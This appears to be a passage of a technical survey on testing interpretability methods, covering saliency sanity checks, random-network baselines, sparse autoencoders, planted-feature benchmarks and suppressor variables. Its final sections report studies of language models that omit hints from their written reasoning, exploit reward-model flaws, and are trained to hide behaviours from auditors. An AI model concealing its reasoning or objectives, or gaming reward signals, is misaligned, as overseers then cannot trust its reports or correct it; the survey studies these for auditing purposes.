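The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially under both tests. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. Their maps did not change in the weight test, even after the experimenters had randomised every layer. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which suggests that this happens because Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image.

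In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$, shows how this can happen. With a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each feature an attribution of $w_i x_i$. For the input (10, 1, 0), weights of (1, 1, 1) give attributions of (10, 1, 0), while random weights of (−0.8, 0.5, −1.2) give (−8, 0.5, 0). The rank correlation between these attributions is 1 if signs are ignored and −0.5 if they are included. The large input value dominates the size of the attribution, and the weights mostly determine its sign.

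For handwritten digits on a black background, Integrated Gradients with a black reference input gives every background pixel a score of zero. The digit's shape therefore appears in the map of any network, even one with random weights.

### How the task and the measure affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can produce a failure by itself. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there. A correct map highlights it, but the map of a random network may highlight it too, simply because nothing else in the picture gives the network anything to respond to. The two maps then agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld therefore write the comparison as an average over tasks:

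$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The original weight test is the special case where $t$ is always the natural task for the images.

They then built tasks in which a random network should respond to the wrong features. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture could contain a digit and an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed every test. In the paired photographs, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one.

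The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model. The method is still not safe on ordinary photographs of one centred object, where the maps of trained and random networks look so alike that a user could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both the gradient and Guided Backprop pass it when the task is suitable.

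The similarity measure is also open to dispute. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, SSIM takes a term that compares their average values, which is never more than 1, and multiplies it by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where cov is the covariance, var is the variance and $c$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average, and the product comes out close to zero when the maps vary a lot. A low SSIM counts as a pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this and conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the attribution. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, which probably helps the plain gradient to pass. They also cite a finding that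 Integrated Gradients passes outright if the comparison keeps the signs.

Their other objection concerns the order of randomisation. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the upper part, now random. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful attribution should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of one network, randomised the rest, and applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. The surface of a lake and the grass still scored low, while a hat and the outline of a fish kept their scores. In ResNets, connections that skip over a layer preserve even more of the original computation. After a layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised,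 the network's scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so similar explanations were appropriate.

This second objection is convincing for the early steps of the cascade, but it does not apply to the last step, where no trained layer remains. Guided Backprop's maps were still unchanged at that step.

Binder and colleagues were trying to explain why two external tests rank attribution methods differently. In a removal test that replaced patches with blurred ones, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is the reverse of their order in the weight test. Removal tests also have faults, so the conflict doesn't show which ranking is right, but it is a reason not to discard a method based on the weight test alone.

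Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs and found that the result depended more on the network than on the attribution method. One of the networks, EfficientDet-D0, contains no ReLU steps. Guided Backprop differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so on this network it was identical to the plain gradient and passed. On another, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced checkerboard patterns in the maps, which raised SSIM even though the pattern had shifted across the image.

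None of these disputes affects the premise that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights, but that is a very low requirement. A method could meet it by using the weights to seed a random number generator and drawing the output as a map. The map would be reproducible and would change completely if any weight changed, so the method would score very well on the weight test, yet the map would contain no information about how the network reached its output. Among real methods, the plain gradient passes the weight test but did worse than a random ranking of pixels when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks.

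### Random networks as a statistical null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this study and lists similar false positives for attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on the network.

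Its own example uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then took the main directions of variation (principal components) at each layer and tested whether each one correlated with the sentiment of the review. Many did so significantly at the usual 5% level. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and about one in twenty unrelated directions would pass at this level by chance.

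A correction removes that artifact, but not the example's other result, that a simple probe on the random network's activations predicted sentiment with better than chance accuracy. The probe detected real information about the words, because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations. The probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network had learned about sentiment.

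The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with a family of random ones. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ the scores from running the whole analysis again on $B$ random networks. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network were another draw from the random family, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores. The chance of a p-value of 5% or less would then be at most 5%, however small $B$ is. The number of random networks only limits the smallest possible p-value, $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

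The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

| Property probed | Model | Against guessing or an untrained baseline | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer far above guessing | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Strongest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers above |
| Latitude and longitude of place names | Pythia-160m | Well above guessing from the first layer | Above in the final layers |

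BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result, because averaging over a sentence favours whatever the individual words carry, and random layers pass that on. In the place-name task, the experimenters kept the trained word embeddings (the vector assigned to each word) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations, presumably because the random networks all scored nearly the same. A small gain can therefore have a tiny p-value, so readers need both numbers.

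The choice of null determines what the test can show. Randomising all the weights removes the effect of training, while randomising all but the embeddings isolates the contribution of the later layers. Shuffling the labels instead tests how much the probe itself can memorise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations. This suits claims about individual neurons but would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its own weights to match and score exactly the same.

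### Several explanations that fit equally well

More data and a correction for multiple tests reduce sampling error, the error from seeing only some inputs or trying only some random seeds. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. For example, infinitely many attributions sum to the same output.

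A small network shows how different circuits, which are sets of internal components said to produce a behaviour, can pass the same test. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, the experimenter sets every component outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A, B\}$, but no general preference for simplicity can choose between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, because $A$ and $B$ play identical parts.

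Intervening on each component separately does settle the question. When $A$ is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. If only $B$ mattered, the output would be 0, so this rules out $\{B\}$. The same experiment on $B$ rules out $\{A\}$, leaving only $\{A, B\}$, which had been rejected in favor of smaller circuits. It was obvious which components to change in this network, but finding an intervention that distinguishes the candidate explanations in a large network is an unsolved problem.

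A comparison with random networks would not have caught the error, because $\{A\}$ reproduces the trained network's behaviour perfectly and would easily beat a random control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting dead-salmon artifacts "a low bar" for this reason, and recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit when the evidence does not single one out. The recommendation also applies to some researchers who hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and aim to find it, because they need evidence that excludes the alternatives.

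### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation vector $x$ as a long list of numbers $z$ and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents, and the function $\sigma$ keeps most of them at zero. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. To check whether latents stand for concepts, researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a latent is active and write a short description. The model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages.

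Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same on versions of these models with weights randomized in several ways, some of which matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word.

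Each description's score is its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The control with random word vectors stayed near chance, so the metric doesn't give high scores to everything. It responds to whether activations carry consistent information about the text, and a random network preserves plenty of that information.

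The latents of trained and random models did differ in how widely their activity spread over the vocabulary. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with the entropy $-\sum_v q_v \log q_v$, where $q_v$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $v$ (a word or part of a word). A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stand for more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly stood for one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate for such a latent. Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, though, because the control with random word vectors had consistently high entropy and no describable latents.

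Other experiments have distinguished trained networks from random ones more successfully. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores distinguished the two in single-layer transformers. This agrees with the results of Heap and colleagues, whose random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes but caught up with trained ones as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so text already has the sparse structure that an autoencoder is designed to find. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare.

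### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder instead of the network it explains. They began with artificial activations built from known directions, which the autoencoder should recover. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely, as seems to happen in real models. They counted a direction as recovered if at least one of the autoencoder's latents had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

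All four autoencoder designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Under the frequencies used, the most common 7–9% of directions supply roughly 50–60% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well while missing nearly all the rare ones. Frequency explains only part of this result, because when every direction was equally common, another design, BatchTopK, recovered just 3 of 3,200 directions and still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting.

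Real language models come with no list of true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts.

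| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best random baseline scored about 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The main finding, that random baselines match trained autoencoders, relies on choosing the best baseline for each metric. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every metric, and the strictly frozen ones were clearly worse at causal editing.

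The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so soft-frozen latents could learn a good deal. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64, so the strong scores do not depend entirely on the looser limit.

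Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests over two language models and three layers, with three random seeds each. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. So training usually helps, though often by a small margin. A score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing that a frozen baseline gets 0.69. The researchers present their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

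Some of the close matches between trained autoencoders and frozen baselines on causal editing can be explained by both scoring about the same as an edit that does nothing. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so such an edit gets 0.5. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen baseline for Llama scored 0.485, even though its explained variance was zero and its probing accuracy was at chance.

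## Testing explanations where the answer is known

The snow in the wolf photographs was planted deliberately, and other experimenters have developed this approach into a systematic test. They plant a feature that determines the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in a similar way, using activations they had built from known directions.

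It is easy to skip confirming which features the network uses, but doing so can make the test invalid. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a dataset with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge of each image. A network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that assumed the network used the objects in both places would have penalised an attribution for correctly ignoring the centre.

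One way to know the correct explanation is to build the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, because trained models that are equally accurate can rely on different features. *AttributionLab* also uses designed networks but warns that testing only on these may give biased results, since attribution methods are meant to work on networks in general.

Several newer benchmarks record only where the planted feature is. The *xaitimesynth* software (Baer, 2026) adds an informative segment to a background signal and records its position. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and counts any attribution to the background as an error, assuming that the network uses the shapes. That assumption is reasonable, but users of either benchmark should still change the planted feature and check that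 the network's output responds.

### Planted artifacts in photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained ordinary networks on data where they could reach high accuracy only by using a planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the new label is independent of the species. They then altered every photograph whose new label was positive, by blurring part of it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or adding a watermark. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$, here 50%, so one that scores above 95% must be using it.

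The network may also classify a photograph as negative because the watermark is missing. The correct answer for an unmarked photograph is therefore the place where the watermark would have been. Writing $R$ for this region and $a_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there. No method consistently came close to 100%. The methods tended to find a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so their maps could mislead a reader about the reason for a negative prediction.

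A target of 100% is slightly too strict, though, because an attribution divides up a score, and high accuracy only shows what determines the predicted class. Suppose the score is $3m + 2b$, where $m$ is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and $b$ describes the plumage and lies between −1 and 1. The score always has the same sign as $m$, so the classifier is never wrong. But when $m = b = 1$ and the reference input is zero, a correct attribution gives 40% of the credit to the plumage. Training on random labels doesn't encourage the score to depend on plumage, but it doesn't rule this out.

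If the labels are still partly related to the species, the correct answer is a range. Zhou and colleagues treated the altered region and the rest of the image as two players, with accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect classifier, the altered region's share of the Shapley value is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. In many of the maps, the region's share fell outside the range.

They also tested attention weights, which some text models use to decide how much each word's internal vector contributes to the result. They randomly labelled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model was more than 97% accurate, which required using the articles because the labels were otherwise random. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.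 Each word's vector already included information from surrounding words, so the model could have identified the article from a neighbouring word's vector.

### Planted words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attributions would help a developer find a shortcut that a text classifier had learned. They inserted invented tokens, new to the data, into copies of real texts. Under the simplest of three rules, a single token determined the label. Under the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present. Under the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The copies made each dataset 20% larger, so the models still had to learn the original task.

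To confirm that the models used the shortcuts, they measured accuracy on new texts in which only the inserted tokens gave the label. Models trained with the shortcuts scored at least 99.7%, and models trained on the original data scored 50%. This is convincing evidence that models used the single-token shortcut, but it is less convincing for the token in context. Every test text for that shortcut contained the context token, so a model that ignored the context token would also have scored 100%. Training should have discouraged models from ignoring it, because some training texts contained only one of the two tokens and kept their original labels. Deleting the context token and rerunning the model would have shown whether the model relied on it.

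The table gives results for SST2, a collection of short film-review extracts. Precision is the share of the highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. BERT is a transformer and the LSTM is an older recurrent design.

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
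| Gradient (length) | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the model. For BERT, the plain gradient finds nearly all the relevant tokens and gradient times input does poorly, while for the LSTM, gradient times input is much better on the two-token rules. A method that always finds exactly one of the two tokens gets a precision of 0.5. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

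Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. A word's gradient has one component per dimension of the word's vector, and a method must reduce these to a single score. Averaging the components instead of taking the gradient's length cut precision for BERT's single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4. On the longer IMDb reviews, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.99 for the same type of shortcut in BERT with mask tokens as the reference input, 0.59 with all zeros, and 0.28 with padding tokens. This is the best evidence so far on how to choose a reference input, at least for this model and task, because the shortcut was planted and the results can be checked against it.

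### Birds built from parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used rendered images of 50 invented bird species in *FunnyBirds*. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The experimenters can remove a whole part and render the picture again, which avoids the grey patches of ordinary removal tests. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training set so that pictures with missing parts would not be out of distribution.

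The known answer here comes from intervening on the model itself. The experimenters remove each part in turn, record how far the score for the correct species falls, and compare the ranking of these drops with the ranking of the parts' attributions:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is Spearman's rank correlation for image $n$, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.79 across 24 combinations of method and network, excluding LIME, for which the score was undefined. Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 scored 0.59, which corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.18. The same method did well at identifying the important parts without ranking them.

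Hesse and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be low either because the methods convey relative importance poorly or because a map with one number per feature is too simple for what the network does. The redundancy that affects other removal tests may also contribute. The 50 species use few of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so several different subsets of parts may each be enough to identify a bird.

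The results also varied between networks, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.75 on VGG16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) lists a dataset of this kind among several for images, and notes that many of the tabular benchmarks define importance only for a dataset as a whole. Those benchmarks can't check an explanation of a single decision.

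### Cues that the user does not suspect

In all these tests the experimenter knows where to look, but a developer checking a new model usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. Then they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

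When shown tagged images, spurious models produced attribution maps that had an SSIM of 0.47 to 0.88 with an ideal map marking only the tag. For normal models shown the same images, the SSIM was 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog photographs, the gradient's maps matched the ideal map better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Some of the highlighting may reflect a real response to the tag that is too weak to change the predicted class. For the blurred background, no method reliably revealed the spurious model even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

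To simulate an unsuspected cue, they compared the two models' maps on images without the cue. When the cue was a tag, the maps differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. This would not help a developer much, because she has no second model to compare hers with, and two sound networks may also produce different maps.

Their experiment with 200 people is more informative. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who hadn't been warned about spurious cues gave the model that relied on them a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they also saw any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made these participants more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with TCAV, which measures how a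 concept chosen by the user affects a class score, but stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting spurious cues the developer does not already know about. The developer still has to come across an image that contains the cue and recognise the highlighted region as a problem. There are also theoretical limits on finding spurious features with attributions.

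### Suppressor variables

These benchmarks assume that there is a correct attribution to compare with. A two-feature example shows that people can agree completely about the data and the model and still disagree about the correct attribution. Suppose a model has to predict $s$ from two measurements:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The disturbance $d$ is independent of $s$, so $x_2$ alone carries no information about the target. But removing the disturbance from $x_1$ requires $x_2$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes. A patient's sex alone doesn't help predict the disease, but it makes the marker easier to interpret.

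In this example, $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, so the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. For the table, $s$ and $d$ are assumed to follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reference input for Integrated Gradients is zero.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, features filled in independently | 4 | −3 |
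| Shapley value, averaged over matching cases | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that $x_2$ should get no credit. They propose the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. Their reasons concern how people use explanations. A doctor who sees credit given to a feature she knows is unrelated to the disease may dismiss a model that is working perfectly. A scientist may report a discovery that doesn't exist. Someone may try to treat a patient by changing $x_2$, which would not affect the disease. Only the covariance in the last row has the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive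 the same result for a more general version of the example.

The argument for giving $x_2$ credit is that the function's output depends on it. If the sensor that measures $x_2$ fails and returns 0, the output changes from 1 to 4. An engineer who dropped the column because its attribution was zero would raise the model's average squared error from 0 to 1. In the medical example, two patients with the same marker level but different sexes get different outputs, and an auditor may well want to know that. Wilming and colleagues themselves show that removal tests assign importance to a suppressor.

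The two positions are incompatible as general rules for attributions. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms requires a non-zero attribution for a feature whenever an input and its reference differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The input (4, 3) and the reference (4, 0) differ only in $x_2$ and have outputs of 1 and 4. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero attribution for $x_2$, which the statistical association property forbids.

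The disagreement comes from considering two different interventions. Raising the disturbance $d$ in the world raises both measurements and leaves the output the same. Changing only the number entered for $x_2$ changes the output. Faithfulness concerns the second intervention, so by that standard $x_2$ deserves credit. But Haufe and colleagues are right that this credit doesn't show that $x_2$ has anything to do with the target, though many readers will infer that it does.

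Planted benchmarks have an answer to this question built in, often unstated. A benchmark that marks only label-related pixels as correct penalises credit to a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting or weather could be suppressors in photographs. A network might then use the background to correct for the lighting on an object. The background in the *Where's Waldo?* images is unrelated to the label, but that alone doesn't make every attribution to it unfaithful. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) aims to reduce credit to suppressors and, as its title shows, counts that credit as an error.

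### Hints planted in a prompt

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation of the answer. The planted-feature design can also test this kind of explanation. The experimenter asks a question with and without a hint, keeps the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

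Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one condition the user suggested an answer, and in another the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

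*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

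When a hint simply gives the answer, a model can use it without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to do a complicated calculation to use a hint, the calculation almost always appeared in its written reasoning. Written reasoning is poor evidence that no simple cue influenced an answer, but it's much better evidence about steps that a model cannot do without writing them down.

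### Models with a hidden behaviour

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective in a language model. They trained it on documents describing fictional flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

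Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. Because they had the data as well as the weights, their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

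*AuditBench* (2026) makes that comparison easier with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it when asked. An automated investigator examined the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that only send prompts and read the replies. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help it. Evidently, an investigator can fail to use the right clue even when a tool produces it, as happened with the people who saw explanations of the spurious dog classifier.

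### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

One objection to all these tests is that a planted cue is too artificial. It usually has a fixed form and predicts the label perfectly, while natural shortcuts may be diffuse and overlap with legitimate evidence. Hidden behaviours have a similar problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow set of texts leaves traces in its activations that reveal the subject of those texts, even when the model processes unrelated text. An auditing tool could succeed by detecting these traces, but a behaviour that developed over ordinary training might not leave them.

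Hesse and colleagues concede that their synthetic birds don't fully represent natural images, but argue that a method should at least explain models trained on them. This argument defends negative results better than positive ones. If a method misses a watermark that entirely determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler cue. But success didn't carry over even from one planted shortcut to another. Gradient times input had perfect precision for the LSTM's single-token shortcut on all three datasets, but only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDb.

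Making the cases more realistic helps to some extent. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts and report that their results stayed largely the same, because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. They recommend using their test alongside benchmarks on natural images. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more natural-looking features.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend a dry run: before explaining the real model, developers train another that is guaranteed to use a certain feature, and check that their chosen method highlights it. Because this model uses the developers' own data and network design, it is a much closer match to the real one than any public benchmark. But the developers choose the feature, so a dry run tests the method only on the kinds of cue they have thought of.

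## What can be concluded from an attribution

An attribution may pick out the right features and still not support what a user concludes from it. A refused applicant, for example, usually wants to know whether raising some feature would raise her score. With Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a positive attribution does not imply that it would, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference.

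### A score with the wrong sign

Take a model with one feature, $f(x) = x^2 - x$, at $x = 1$, and let the reference input be $\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$ with equal probability. The output at $x = 1$ is 0. The average output on the reference inputs is 0.75, because $x^2$ is 0.75 for both and the $-x$ terms cancel. With only one feature, completeness leaves a single possible attribution:

$$f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = 0 - 0.75 = -0.75$$

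The slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = +1$, so raising $x$ a little raises the output. At $x = 1.1$, for instance, the output is 0.11. The score of −0.75 is correct as a comparison with the reference inputs, but anyone who lowered $x$ slightly because the score is negative would get a lower output.

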